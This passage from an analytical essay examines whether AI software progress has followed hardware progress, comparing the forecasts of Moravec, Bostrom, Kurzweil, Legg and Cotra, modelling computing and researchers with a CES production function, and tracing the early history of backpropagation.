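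A better test is to compare progress before and after computers became fast in a field that researchers thought was short of knowledge. Grace quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis on one such field, extracting facts from news stories. In 1979, in the middle of the 1-MIPS period, a graduate student's program called FRUMP got about 40 percent of the facts right in stories on earthquakes and a few other subjects. About thirty-five years later, after at least twenty years of extensive work, Davis thought that the best systems got around 65 percent right. He warned that the two figures are not comparable, since FRUMP was a demonstration on narrow material. Still, an enormous increase in computing power had brought a modest gain, as Hanson's knowledge-limited researchers would have predicted. Davis's assessment applies only to the time when he gave it, and AI Impacts, a research project that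 republished Grace's findings, added that machine learning had generally seen much more progress by 2017.

### Measuring hardware and algorithms separately

Grace mainly wanted to measure how fast algorithms improve, and she concentrated on six areas where improvement is easy to measure: logical satisfiability, game playing, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, operations research and machine learning. She found that the gains from better algorithms had been roughly 50 to 100 percent as large as those from better hardware. This fits neither extreme of the debate well, because faster chips accounted for at least half of the progress but better algorithms also contributed substantially.

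The clearest evidence on algorithms comes from tests on fixed hardware. A satisfiability program tries to make a logical formula true by setting each of its variables to true or false. An international competition for such programs used the same computers in 2007 and 2009, and the winning times on problems that appeared in both contests fell by about 13 percent a year. In operations research, later testers ran old and new versions of the solvers for one important kind of planning problem on modern machines, and found that the solvers had roughly doubled in speed every year.

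For other areas, Grace had to estimate the effect of hardware and subtract it from total progress. Chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades. Her estimates are consistent with hardware supplying about half of that, but she called them very noisy. In 2008, for example, a Swedish rating list moved to faster computers at about the same time as a much stronger program arrived, so the jump in its ratings reflects both changes. Go programs improved by about one stone (a unit of handicap) a year, and hardware again seems to have supplied about half. In factoring, the record number grew by about 5.5 digits a year while the computing used for a record rose ten-thousandfold, and Grace could not separate the contributions of hardware and software.

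The sample probably exaggerates algorithmic progress. Grace took the physics figures from a report that argued for funding large simulations, and its writers had reason to choose impressive examples. Sherry and Thompson's *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (2021) is a wider survey that groups algorithms into families by the problem they solve. About half the families improved little or not at all. The rest typically improved as fast as hardware or faster, at least on problems of moderate size. Researchers in every family had access to faster computers, so better hardware cannot be enough to produce better algorithms, although some families may already have had nearly the best algorithm possible.

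Even knowing exactly how much computing power and algorithms each added to performance would not test Moravec's reply, which is about whether researchers would have found the better algorithms without the better machines. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) has the same problem. It attributes half or more of all improvement in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration to computing power, but that share includes the changes in algorithms needed to use the power, which a skeptic would count as ideas.

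Hanson proposed a link after reading a draft of Grace's report. In *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms* (2013), a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he was puzzled that algorithms and hardware had improved at similar rates, although large companies make chips and small groups of specialists write algorithms. He suggested that there may always be plenty of decent ideas for algorithms, most of them hard to explore on existing machines. Better hardware lets people explore more of them, and some turn out to work better than the old methods. This is the trials claim, on which Hanson had pressed Moravec harder than anyone else had. He later added that people might already know algorithms that are worth using only on large machines because they have a large fixed overhead. In that case, better hardware would let people adopt an idea but wouldn't help them discover it.

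Hanson's version can be tested. The speed of single processors had recently begun to rise more slowly, while manufacturers kept adding more processors that work in parallel. If hardware drives algorithm research, algorithms that can divide their work among many processors should keep improving as before, while those that must proceed one step at a time should improve more slowly. We would not expect that difference if a common cause, such as better programming tools, drove progress in both hardware and algorithms.

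Grace's report also quotes an AI researcher's description of the mechanism. In a 2013 email, Yann LeCun explained how Geoffrey Hinton's team had won the 2012 ImageNet contest for recognizing objects in photographs, with an error rate of 15 percent compared with 25 percent for everyone else. The team ran its program on graphics processors, chips that do many calculations at once, and could train a model in about a week on a single machine. It then spent eight months trying tricks and settings. In that time, one machine running continuously could finish about thirty-five week-long runs, while a machine a tenth as fast would have finished three. LeCun also made clear that the underlying method was his own "good old convolutional net", so the extra trials improved an established idea and were not needed to discover it.

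## Who else expected software to follow hardware, and for what reasons?

Moravec expected engineers to reach intelligence through many small improvements, a path that "demands no great theories or insights" (*Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, 2000). Other forecasters also expected software to arrive at about the same time as adequate hardware, or soon after, but for different reasons. Evidence against one of these reasons may not weaken the others.

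### Learning from the brain

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom made a case for superhuman AI by about 2033. He took Moravec's estimate of the brain's capacity, 10¹⁴ operations per second, as his lower limit. For the upper limit, he assumed 10¹¹ neurons with 5,000 connections each, carrying 100 signals a second at 5 bits per signal, and rounded the product to 10¹⁷. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 ran at 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. If speeds doubled every 12 to 18 months, the best supercomputers would pass the lower limit between 2004 and 2008 and the upper limit between 2015 and 2024. AI researchers might wait up to another decade for access to such machines.

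For the software, Bostrom proposed a large artificial neural network, a program made of many simple units whose connections change with experience. It would learn as a child does, from cameras, microphones and contact with people. Engineers would still need the brain's learning rules and a suitable starting structure, but he thought both were fairly simple. When experimenters rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the cortex that normally handles hearing, that part became sensitive to visual features. People blind since early childhood can use their visual cortex to read Braille. If one part of the cortex can learn to do what another normally does, the genes probably do not specify a separate program for each, so neuroscientists have less to discover. Bostrom's "wild guess" was that they would know enough in about fifteen years, by 2012.

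Bostrom's argument uses the floor claim, since he thought that the AI of the 1970s and 1980s "couldn't possibly have succeeded" on its hardware. It also uses a form of the crude-program claim, because he expected a few simple rules in a big network to replace most hand-written knowledge. It hardly uses the trials claim, because he expected computers to get faster while neuroscientists learned about the cortex, with faster computers helping the neuroscientists mainly by running their simulations. He therefore had a reason to expect the software at about the same time as the hardware, but only a weak reason to think the hardware would produce it.

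Bostrom said the problem would be unexpectedly hard if each mental ability depended on its own complicated inborn structure. In an October 2005 postscript, he reported that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, beyond Moravec's figure for the brain, but that there seemed to have been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. In a March 2008 postscript, he still saw no major breakthrough and explained that he had only meant to present the case for superintelligence by 2033, to which he gave a probability below 50 percent. The hardware had arrived on schedule without the software, although he had allowed for AI laboratories getting such machines years later.

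Bostrom also doubted backpropagation, a learning rule that adjusts each connection in a network according to its share of the error in the output. He thought it worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but scaled badly beyond that. Developers now use it to train language models with billions of adjustable connections. The success of these models supports his confidence in large networks that learn, but counts against his view that neuroscience would have to supply a better rule first.

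The inventor Ray Kurzweil also based his argument on the brain, but in much greater detail. Answering critics on Edge, a website where scientists and other thinkers debate, he agreed that adequate hardware was "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for human-level AI. He wrote that the brain consists of hundreds of regions with different neurons and wiring, and he expected detailed models of all of them within thirty years. He cited Lloyd Watts, who had modeled more than a dozen regions involved in hearing. A speech recognition system that used these models as its first stage could pick out one speaker against background noise, which earlier systems could not do.

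Kurzweil could not rely on programmers alone, because he estimated that their productivity doubled about every six years, while computing power per dollar doubled about every year. Over thirty years, those rates multiply productivity by 32 and computing power per dollar by a billion. Brain scanning seemed to offer a faster source of software because, by his account, its speed and cost-effectiveness also doubled every year. But someone still has to work out which details in a scan matter and what they do. Kurzweil's version therefore needs both the floor claim and the assumption that understanding of the brain keeps pace with scanning. It would fail if scientists had accurate models of most brain regions and computers fast enough to run them, and still could not reproduce what the brain does. His explanation would also be wrong if developers reached human-level AI without such models, even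 if they did so by the date he predicted.

### Cheap computing as an incentive

Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, formed his view around 2001 after reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, but his argument does not depend on neuroscience. He told Patel in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)* that the book convinced him that computing power and the world's stock of data would both grow exponentially for decades. Scalable algorithms keep improving when they receive more of both, so as computing power and data become abundant, "the value of highly scalable algorithms gets higher and higher". This gives people more reason to look for such algorithms, and Legg thought it very likely that they would find some. Each success would then make computing and data more valuable and attract more investment.

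Legg also expected that during the 2020s developers would be able to train models on far more data than a person experiences in a lifetime, which would eventually lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a machine that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people typically can. In a 2011 blog post he left his forecast unchanged, with a mean date of 2028. He told Patel there was a 50 percent chance of AGI by that year. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he has since repeated those odds for an agent that can handle most people's typical cognitive tasks, and expects AI that covers the full range of human thought three to six years later.

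Legg makes the reward claim. A reward makes people search, but it doesn't guarantee that there is anything to find. Medieval alchemists had a strong incentive to turn lead into gold, but no chemical process can do it. Legg must also assume that scalable algorithms exist and that researchers can discover them. Years of heavy spending without finding one would be strong evidence against his argument.

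The timing of investment is also a problem for Legg. He told Patel that ImageNet "was very influential in attracting investment to the field", so much of the money came after a visible success. His feedback loop allows for that, but it then explains the growth after the breakthrough better than the breakthrough itself. He has stronger support in his observation that researchers about to publish an idea often find that someone else has a very similar one with good results. Such simultaneous discoveries suggest that shared conditions matter more than any one person's insight. Cheap computing is one of those conditions, but so are shared data and published research.

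Legg didn't think more computing power would be enough by itself. In his view, language models lacked the brain's ability to learn specific facts quickly and keep them. He expected the solution to be "architectural in nature", meaning a change in the model's design. He therefore relied less than Bostrom on the crude-program claim and more on people continuing to invent things.

### What if the software is late?

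Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, attributed this general argument to Moravec, the AI theorist Ray Solomonoff and the writer Vernor Vinge. They asked what would happen if software took much longer than hardware. In the blog post *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg reviewed the evidence and found that in many fields the link between hardware and AI performance was "pretty weak, but not non-existent". Faster machines had allowed great improvements in chess, text processing and vision, but better software had often produced bigger jumps. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically.

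Sandberg suspected that AI had serial bottlenecks, steps that people must complete one after another. He thought 10,000 researchers working for one year probably could not beat 1,000 working for ten, because people need time to design an experiment and can't move on until they have its results. This is an objection to the trials claim. Suppose a discovery takes twenty experiments in sequence, each with two months of human work and one month of computing. The project would take five years, and an infinitely fast computer would shorten it only to three years and four months.

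Shulman and Sandberg then compared an early arrival of AI with a late one. If hardware is the limit, the first human-level AI will need nearly all the computing its developers can afford, so they can't run many copies, and any further explosion in machine intelligence has to wait for more hardware. If software is the limit, computers keep improving while researchers work on the software, and the developers will have far more computing power than one AI needs. They call this surplus a "hardware overhang". If computing power per dollar doubles every two years and the software comes twenty years after the hardware, a budget that would once have run one AI can immediately run about a thousand. Sandberg concluded that an early arrival would probably be gradual, and a late one sudden and dangerous.

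But a late program leaves spare hardware only if it is reasonably efficient. If the crude-program claim is right, the first working program may be so wasteful that it needs nearly all the hardware available, whatever year it appears. The crude-program claim therefore weakens the prediction of a large overhang. A late first AI that could barely run on the largest machines of its day would refute the prediction.

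### Cotra's assumption about training

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at a large grant-making foundation, gave the reply its most detailed numerical form in a 2020 draft report. According to Epoch AI's summary, *Grokking bioanchors*, she estimated how much compute it would take to train a "transformative model" with 2020 methods. Copies of such a model, running together, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She then projected when an AI project could afford to train one, allowing for cheaper hardware, larger budgets and better algorithms.

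In a later report for the same foundation, Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson extended Cotra's framework to AGI and spelled out the assumption about software. He assumed that, with enough computing power, the experts of 2020 could have trained AGI using the ideas and algorithms of the time, given "~2-5 years to experiment with the new quantity of compute" and design the training run. To get a date from this, Cotra also had to treat computing as the main bottleneck, so that AI arrives at about the time the compute becomes affordable.

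The assumption applies the crude-program claim to general intelligence and includes a few years of trials. New ideas can reduce the computing needed for training, but the assumption doesn't require any. Epoch AI gives several reasons for treating computing as the bottleneck. One is the floor claim, that researchers had proposed many successful methods decades before they had the computing to make them competitive. Another is that the performance of AI models had improved in a regular way as developers used more training compute. Epoch AI also points out that compute had grown by a factor of 10 billion since 2010, while the efficiency of algorithms had grown by a factor of only 44 since 2012. That comparison is less convincing, because the input that grows more slowly may be the one holding the field back.

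Cotra's estimates are far higher than those of earlier forecasters because training a model takes much more computation than running it. Bostrom and Moravec estimated the speed a computer needs to do a brain's work in real time. Cotra gave 65 percent of the weight to estimates for training a neural network with about the brain's processing power. These centered on 10³² to 10³⁷ FLOP, depending mainly on how long a model must act before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. That time might be one second or, at the extreme, about thirty years. A machine performing 10¹⁴ operations per second, Moravec's figure for the brain, would take about 30 billion years to complete even 10³² operations. Knowing when such a machine will become cheap is therefore little help in predicting when a laboratory could train a mind.

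Cotra told Filan (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, that her estimates of the required computation spanned about 22 orders of magnitude. At the rates she assumed for hardware prices, spending and algorithms, before any of them level off, that range equals fifty to sixty years of progress. Two to five years of experiments make little difference by comparison. Her median date was 2050, but it was also sensitive to her other inputs. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* notes that in 2022 she moved the median to 2040. The same post shows that it moves to around 2090 when her model uses a panel of experienced forecasters' views on prices, spending and algorithms.

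A training run that used the required compute and still fell short after several years of experiments would refute the assumption. But the medians of Cotra's estimates range from 10²⁸ FLOP, based on a human lifetime of learning, to 10⁴¹, based on the whole evolution of nervous systems. A failure at 10²⁸ would rule out only the lowest estimate, which she gave 5 percent of the weight.

### Yudkowsky's objection and the answers to it

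Yudkowsky attacked Cotra's method in 2021 as the latest in a line of failed attempts to use biology to predict when AI will arrive. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* opens with an imaginary conversation set in 1988, in which Moravec predicts strong AI around 2010 because supercomputers will then perform 10 trillion operations per second. Yudkowsky notes that the hardware forecast was nearly perfect, since supercomputers reached that speed in 2008. He uses the example to show that someone can predict hardware correctly and still be wrong about when AI will arrive.

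Yudkowsky's example is unfair to Moravec because it uses the date for the largest machines, while Moravec was waiting for cheap ones. In his 2004 account of his forecasts, Moravec wrote that by the mid-1980s he thought it unlikely that even a supercomputer would be available for AI. His 1988 book forecast that a $10,000 computer would reach 10 trillion operations per second by about 2020 or 2030. Correcting the date removes a failed prediction but does not answer the objection, because Moravec still did not know how much computing an intelligent program would need.

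Yudkowsky thought a designer who understood minds well could build one that needed fewer operations per second than the brain usefully performs. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so the brain must do a great deal in parallel. A chip can perform a billion steps one after another. A fast serial machine can also imitate a parallel one, while the reverse isn't generally possible. He added that the brain's computing is about half a million times less energy-efficient than physics allows. This is weaker evidence, since a brain could waste energy on every operation without performing any unnecessary ones.

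If Yudkowsky is right, the minimum computing needed for AI falls as knowledge grows, and nobody can find it by measuring brains. But he also accepted that people who know less can succeed with more computing, which is close to the crude-program claim. His objection doesn't imply that AI will come late. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a review of the dispute, reports that he expected AI sooner than Cotra did and had made an even-odds bet on 2030, though not entirely seriously. To refute him, a forecaster would have to estimate in advance how much computing new abilities need, and be right often enough to rule out luck.

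Cotra's defenders answered that her method can be useful without giving an exact date. Training one enormous model is an unusually brute-force approach, so Epoch AI suggests treating her result as a "soft upper bound", since better ideas could only make the date earlier. Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI*, an introduction to the method, refers skeptical readers to a defense of it as "bounding, not pinpointing". An upper bound allows for unknown future ideas, as long as they can only help. But it holds only if brute force would work at roughly the scale Cotra estimated, and Yudkowsky said we do not know whether it would.

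Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* found that Cotra's assumptions about spending and computing per dollar were close. She had also assumed that the efficiency of algorithms would double every two to three years, a gain of 26 to 41 percent a year, but the post gives an Epoch AI estimate of a factor of 3.0 a year. Over a decade, Cotra's rates would multiply efficiency by 10 to 32, and Epoch's by about 59,000. This supports Yudkowsky's view that progress in knowledge is hard to chart. It is also somewhat encouraging for hardware optimists, because software improved faster than Cotra, who is one of them, had assumed.

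### Delays without measurements

Several forecasters gave separate dates for the hardware and the software, so we can calculate the delay they expected. Foresight Institute's *Early retirement* quotes Kurzweil's prediction that a $1,000 computer would match the brain by around 2020 and that the software would be "largely mastered" by 2029. Solomonoff, in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), expected the hardware for human-level AI in particular fields to cost about $100,000 in 2005, but he gave a range of 2001 to 2055 for the AI itself.

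| Forecaster | Adequate hardware | Software | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff | 2005 | 2001–2055 | from 4 years early to 50 years late |
| Bostrom, lower brain estimate | 2004–2008 | about 2012 | 4 to 8 years |
| Kurzweil | about 2020 | by 2029 | up to about 9 years |
| Davidson, extending Cotra | no single date | after experiments at the new scale | 2 to 5 years |

Legg gave no separate delay. Bostrom's figure comes from a guess about neuroscience, Kurzweil's is the gap between two predictions, and Davidson's is part of the definition of a hypothetical experiment. None of the figures in the table is a measurement of how long software took to follow hardware in earlier cases. Shulman and Sandberg stated the delay as an explicit premise of the argument they were questioning, but they gave different numbers for it. In the abstract of their 2010 paper, they allow two decades for the software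 and put human-level AI before 2060. In his blog summary of the same year, Sandberg allows thirty years and puts an intelligence explosion by 2070.

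## How do computing power and researchers combine to produce discoveries?

On 28 March 1998, ten days into his exchange with Hanson, Moravec posted a small model of Hanson's hypothetical plan to fire most researchers and give the rest bigger computers. It was the closest he came to calculating a delay.

### Moravec's four scenarios

Moravec supposed that a researcher costs $100,000 a year and that a workstation, with full support, costs another $100,000. In year 1 the workstation runs at 100 MIPS, a millionth of the 10⁸ MIPS that an AI with full human performance needs. The price of computing power halves every year, and twice the money always buys twice the power.

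He began with 1,000 researchers, each with one workstation, costing $200 million a year in total. Multiplying a machine's power by a million takes about twenty doublings, so their workstations become fast enough in year 20. He then fired some of the researchers and spent the money on computers for the others. Each doubling of the power per researcher brings the date forward by one year.

The table compares Moravec's figures with what the remaining researchers could afford if they kept the whole $200 million. Computing power is given in multiples of one baseline workstation.

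| Researchers | Computing each, Moravec | Hardware suffices, Moravec | Computing each, full budget | Hardware suffices, full budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | year 20 | 1 | year 20 |
| 500 | 2 | year 19 | 3 | year 19 |
| 125 | 8 | year 17 | 15 | year 17 |
| 10 | 100 | year 14 | 199 | year 13 |

When Moravec reduced the number of researchers in his calculation, he gave the departing researchers' workstations to those who remained but did not spend the saved salaries on more computing. With 500 researchers, for example, salaries take $50 million and leave $150 million for machines. That is $300,000 each, three times the baseline. The omission hardly affects his dates, because salaries were half the original budget. Adding them can at most double the computing, and a doubling shifts the dates by only one year.

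A more serious problem is that the ten remaining researchers might not be able to do the work. The original thousand would put in 20,000 researcher-years by year 20, while the ten would put in 140 by year 14. Their supercomputers would not make up the difference in trials, because redistributing the machines does not increase the field's total computing in any year. That total doubles annually, and the ten would stop almost seven years earlier, so they would have used only about a hundredth as much computing as the thousand would have used by year 20.

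Moravec thought that ten people could not do enough trial and error in the time available. He estimated that information technology was retracing the evolution of nervous systems about 10 million times as fast as nature had, but only because hundreds of thousands of workers were contributing. Many of their contributions depended on luck, he wrote, and luck depends on "having enough lottery tickets".

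He also noted that few applications would justify an AI costing $10 million a year, so the public might have to wait several more years for it. On his assumptions, that price falls to $100,000 in year 20. Firing researchers could therefore bring forward the first AI but not the first cheap one, unless the ten also found a program that needed less computing.

### The later of two dates

In Moravec's model, AI in effect arrives once the hardware is fast enough and researchers have made enough trials. The researchers start in year 1, so they may have finished their trials by the time the hardware is fast enough, in which case AI arrives without further delay. Sandberg's version of the hardware argument, in *Why early singularities are softer*, instead allows a fixed period for developing the software after cheap human-level processors arrive, which happens in 2040 in his example.

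Suppose success takes 2,000 researcher-years. A thousand researchers finish in two years and then wait until year 20 for adequate hardware. With 125 researchers, the work takes 16 years and the hardware is adequate in year 17, so firing the others brings AI forward by three years. But if success takes 20,000 researcher-years, the thousand finish in year 20, just as the hardware becomes adequate, while the 125 need 160 years. Whether firing researchers speeds up AI therefore depends on how much work is required, which Moravec did not estimate.

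This calculation also leaves out the main point of Moravec's reply, that a researcher with a faster machine can make more trials in a year. Four days earlier, he had said that if a company such as Microsoft greatly increased its researchers' computing power, he expected their work to speed up, though by less than the increase in power. He thought commercial competition would find the best trade-off between faster computers and more researchers, which he called "faster typewriters and more monkeys".

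Hanson replied on the day Moravec posted the model. He called it a start, but wanted a "production function", an economist's term for a formula that gives output from the quantities of the inputs. This one would give the number of successful trials per year from the speed of the machines and the number of researchers. Given that function, the number of successes needed, and the expected improvement in hardware, one could work out the best research plan.

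Hanson added that if extra workers were always as productive as the first, the best plan would be to stop research at once and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough. In the 20,000 researcher-year case, 7.3 million people could finish in one day. The plan is absurd because they would duplicate one another's work and have no earlier results to build on. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, allow for this by raising total research effort to a power λ, which is at most 1. If λ were 0.5, multiplying the staff by 100 would make research only ten times as fast. The 7.3 million people would then need about 85 days, and their salaries would cost 85 times the original amount.

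When someone already knows how to do a long calculation, waiting for a faster computer can finish it sooner. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* assumes that computer speed doubles every 18 months and calculates when to buy the machine. If a job would take T months today, waiting s months and then running it takes a total of s + T × 2^(−s/18) months. This total is smallest when the run itself takes about 26 months. A job that would take twenty years on today's machine should therefore wait almost five years, and it will finish about seven years from now. Waiting helps less when researchers are still looking for a method, because the result of each trial helps them choose the next.

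Each trial also becomes less likely to improve on the best result as the search goes on. Kortum (1997), in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, modeled research as random draws from a range of possible techniques, where a new technique is useful only if it beats the best one so far. If the range stays the same, the second draw has a one-in-two chance of setting a record and the thousandth has a one-in-a-thousand chance. A thousand draws produce about seven records on average, and a million produce only about fourteen. Steady progress therefore requires exponential growth in the number of trials. Cheaper computing could supply that growth, but only if the number of trials grows as fast as the computing power.

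### A formula with two inputs

Whether trials keep pace depends on how easily computing can replace researchers. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which John Hicks and Joan Robinson introduced independently in 1932 and 1933, according to HET Website's *The Elasticity of Substitution*. In 1961, as *The Origins of the CES Production Function* (2020) recounts, Kenneth Arrow and three colleagues introduced a production function in which the elasticity is the same at every combination of inputs. Applied to research, it is

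F = [aC^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

Here F is research output per year, C is the computing available for experiments, and L is research labor. We can measure all three relative to a starting year, so each begins at 1. The number a, between 0 and 1, is the weight on computing, and 1 − a is the weight on labor. The number r, which can't exceed 1, determines how easily one input can replace the other.

To get the elasticity from r, consider a laboratory deciding how to spend its budget. A small addition to computing raises output by a(F/C)^(1−r) per unit, and a small addition to labor raises it by (1 − a)(F/L)^(1−r) per unit. The laboratory gets the most for its money when the last dollar spent on each input adds the same amount. If w is the cost of a unit of labor and p the cost of a unit of computing, this happens when

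C/L = [(a/(1 − a)) × (w/p)]^(1/(1−r))

The exponent 1/(1 − r) is the elasticity of substitution. When it is 2, halving the price of computing leads the laboratory to use four times as much computing per researcher. At an elasticity of 1 it uses twice as much, so its budget split does not change. At 0.5 it uses only 1.4 times as much and spends a smaller share of its budget on computing. Whitfill and Wu used this relation to estimate the elasticity at four AI companies, and got 2.58 or about zero depending on how they counted the computing input.

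With an elasticity of zero, researchers and computers are useful only in fixed proportions, like drivers and trucks. With an infinite elasticity, the same amount of computing can always replace one researcher, however few researchers remain. An elasticity of 1 corresponds to r = 0, where the formula would divide by zero. As r approaches 0, the formula approaches F = C^a × L^(1−a), which economists call the Cobb-Douglas function.

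In this example, computing and labor have equal weight (a = 0.5), the number of researchers stays fixed, and computing rises tenfold. If the elasticity is 2, then r = 0.5 and F = (0.5 × √10 + 0.5)² = 4.3. If the elasticity is 1, F = √10 = 3.2. If it is 0.5, then r = −1 and F = 1/(0.5/10 + 0.5) = 1.8. In the last case, more computing shrinks only the term 0.5/10. The researchers' term of 0.5 remains, so output cannot exceed 2 however much computing is added.

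The last column of the next table applies this to a search that would take 1,000 years at the starting pace. It assumes that computing power doubles every year while the number of researchers and the size of each experiment stay the same.

| Elasticity | Output, computing × 2 | Output, computing × 10 | Output, computing × 1,000,000 | Length of the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.46 | 4.3 | about 250,000 | 11 years |
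| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 1,000 | 17 years |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | just under 2 | 501 years |

In Moravec's main scenario, the hardware becomes sufficient for AI in year 20. At an elasticity of 1 or 2, the researchers have finished their trials by then, so AI arrives without delay. At an elasticity of 0.5, AI arrives about 480 years later.

Nobody knows how many trials the search will require, and the elasticity determines how much that matters. If the search required a thousand times as many trials as expected, it would end about ten years later at an elasticity of 2 and about twenty years later at an elasticity of 1. At 0.5 it would take 500,000 years. When computing substitutes well for researchers, someone who badly underestimates the difficulty of the problem can still predict the date roughly correctly.

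These results apply only to the trials claim. In the formula, output rises smoothly from the smallest machine to the largest, with no floor. Someone who accepts the floor claim has to add a minimum speed as a separate condition, as Moravec did with his 10⁸ MIPS.

### Two shortages

With equal weights, swapping computing and labor in the formula doesn't change the result. So if unlimited computing can at most double the output of a fixed number of researchers, unlimited researchers can at most double the output of a fixed stock of computers.

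Writers on AI now usually discuss the second case. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers what would happen if AI systems could do AI research, making research labor almost unlimited while the stock of chips stayed the same. With equal weights, research could become at most twice as fast if r = −1 (an elasticity of 0.5), four times as fast if r = −0.5 (0.67) and 32 times as fast if r = −0.2 (0.83). The same limits apply to Moravec's reply if we hold researchers fixed and make computing unlimited.

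Someone who argues from a low elasticity that AI researchers would soon run short of computing therefore can't consistently expect cheap computing alone to produce many discoveries. Hanson's imagined millions of researchers and Moravec's ten with supercomputers are opposite cases of the same problem, a shortage of one input. A person can still believe that one shortage is more serious at a particular time, because that depends on which input is scarcer.

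At an elasticity of 0.5, when computing is at a tenth of its starting level in the example, a 1 percent increase in computing raises output by 0.91 percent. At ten times the starting level, the same increase raises output by only 0.09 percent. Moravec could thus have been right in 1998 that computing set the pace of AI, but a decade of cheaper machines could make the same claim false. At an elasticity of 2, the two figures are 0.24 and 0.76 percent, so computing matters more as it becomes plentiful.

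Sandberg put the increase since 1970 at a billionfold for hardware capacity and twentyfold for people. With equal weights in 1970, these increases would have raised research output fortyfold at an elasticity of 0.5, about 140,000-fold at 1 and 250-million-fold at 2, so the result depends heavily on the elasticity. Sandberg's observation that machine intelligence had not improved nearly as much as hardware is only weak evidence for the lowest figure, because ideas may also have become harder to find, as in Kortum's model. The equal weights are also a guess, and if computing was the scarcer input in 1970, it should have a larger weight and the fortyfold figure would be too low.

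### Why the formula may fail over large changes

The table also shows why it is hard to measure the elasticity precisely enough to use it. When computing doubles, the three elasticities give outputs of 1.33, 1.41 and 1.46, differences that could easily be lost in the noise of real data. When computing rises a millionfold, the highest output is more than 100,000 times the lowest. Forethought points out that economists often estimate elasticities from data in which the ratio of labor to capital (machines and buildings) varies by only about a factor of two. Economists have never tested the formula across many factors of ten. Even a precise estimate from a narrow range would not show that the elasticity stays constant outside it, because economists adopted the constant form largely for mathematical convenience.

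There is reason to expect the elasticity to rise over time, since studies that follow an economy for longer tend to find higher values. Forethought cites an explanation by the economist Charles Jones. In the short run, a firm that suddenly has more workers lacks the machines to employ them well, but over the years it invents ways of working that suit its new mix of inputs. Something similar happened in character recognition when learning programs replaced hand-coded ones. An elasticity measured while programs were still hand-coded would have underestimated what cheap computing could eventually do. But someone had to invent the learning methods first, and the formula doesn't predict when such inventions will happen.

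L is also a weak point because it counts all researchers equally. Moravec wanted his ten survivors to be the best available. Forethought reports a survey by Eli Lifland and Dan Kokotajlo in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher were as good as the best employee instead of the median one. Their median guess was six times. If each of Moravec's ten did the work of six ordinary researchers, they would count as sixty. To fit 20,000 researcher-years into fourteen years, the ten would have to count as more than 1,400.

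The weights may also change. Moravec had hoped since 1976 that computers would take over part of the researchers' own work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this by treating research as many tasks that substitute poorly for one another. Better technology yields more research per unit of computing and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. In the worked example, with an elasticity of 0.5, cutting the researchers' weight from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the limit on output from 2 to 10, and cutting it to 0.01 raises the limit to 100. Cheap computing could then overcome a shortage of researchers even though it substitutes poorly for them in the tasks they still do.

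## Did the ideas behind deep learning wait for faster computers?

Most of the prominent AI systems of the past decade use deep learning, in which a neural network with many layers learns from examples. Researchers had invented several of its basic methods by 1990, but the results that made it famous began around 2010, after computers had become thousands of times faster. A hardware optimist can conclude that the methods needed faster computers to produce those results. A skeptic can answer that people found the ideas on slow machines, so cheap computing did not lead to their discovery.

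To judge between them, we need to know what computing did in each case. It may have helped people find a new idea by making experiments easier to run. It may have shown that an already published idea worked. Or a shortage of computing may have led people to reject a good idea, which they took up again when machines improved.

### Backpropagation and convolution, 1986 to 1998

Backpropagation, the learning rule that Bostrom doubted, adjusts a network's weights (the settings on its connections) to reduce its error. For example, a simple network might multiply its input by one weight and the result by another. With an input of 1 and weights of 2 and 3, it outputs 6, but the right answer is 5. A small change in the first weight changes the output by three times as much, because the second weight multiplies it by 3, and a small change in the second weight changes the output by twice as much. Backpropagation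 calculates these sensitivities by working backward from the output, then adjusts each weight in proportion to its sensitivity. Lowering each weight by a hundredth of its sensitivity gives weights of 1.97 and 2.98, and the output falls to 5.87. Training repeats this over many examples.

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) dates the invention of backpropagation to 1963 and a reinvention to 1976, the year of Moravec's first essay. The method became popular only after David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published it in 1986. In *Deep Learning Hardware* (2019), Yann LeCun, who built some of the first practical neural networks, partly blames hardware for the wait. Multiplication was slow on early machines, so researchers used artificial neurons that were either on or off, which need only addition. Backpropagation needs neurons whose output varies smoothly. According to LeCun,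 such neurons became practical only when workstations approached a million multiply-and-add steps a second. Slow machines therefore didn't stop people from inventing backpropagation, but they discouraged people from building the networks it could train.

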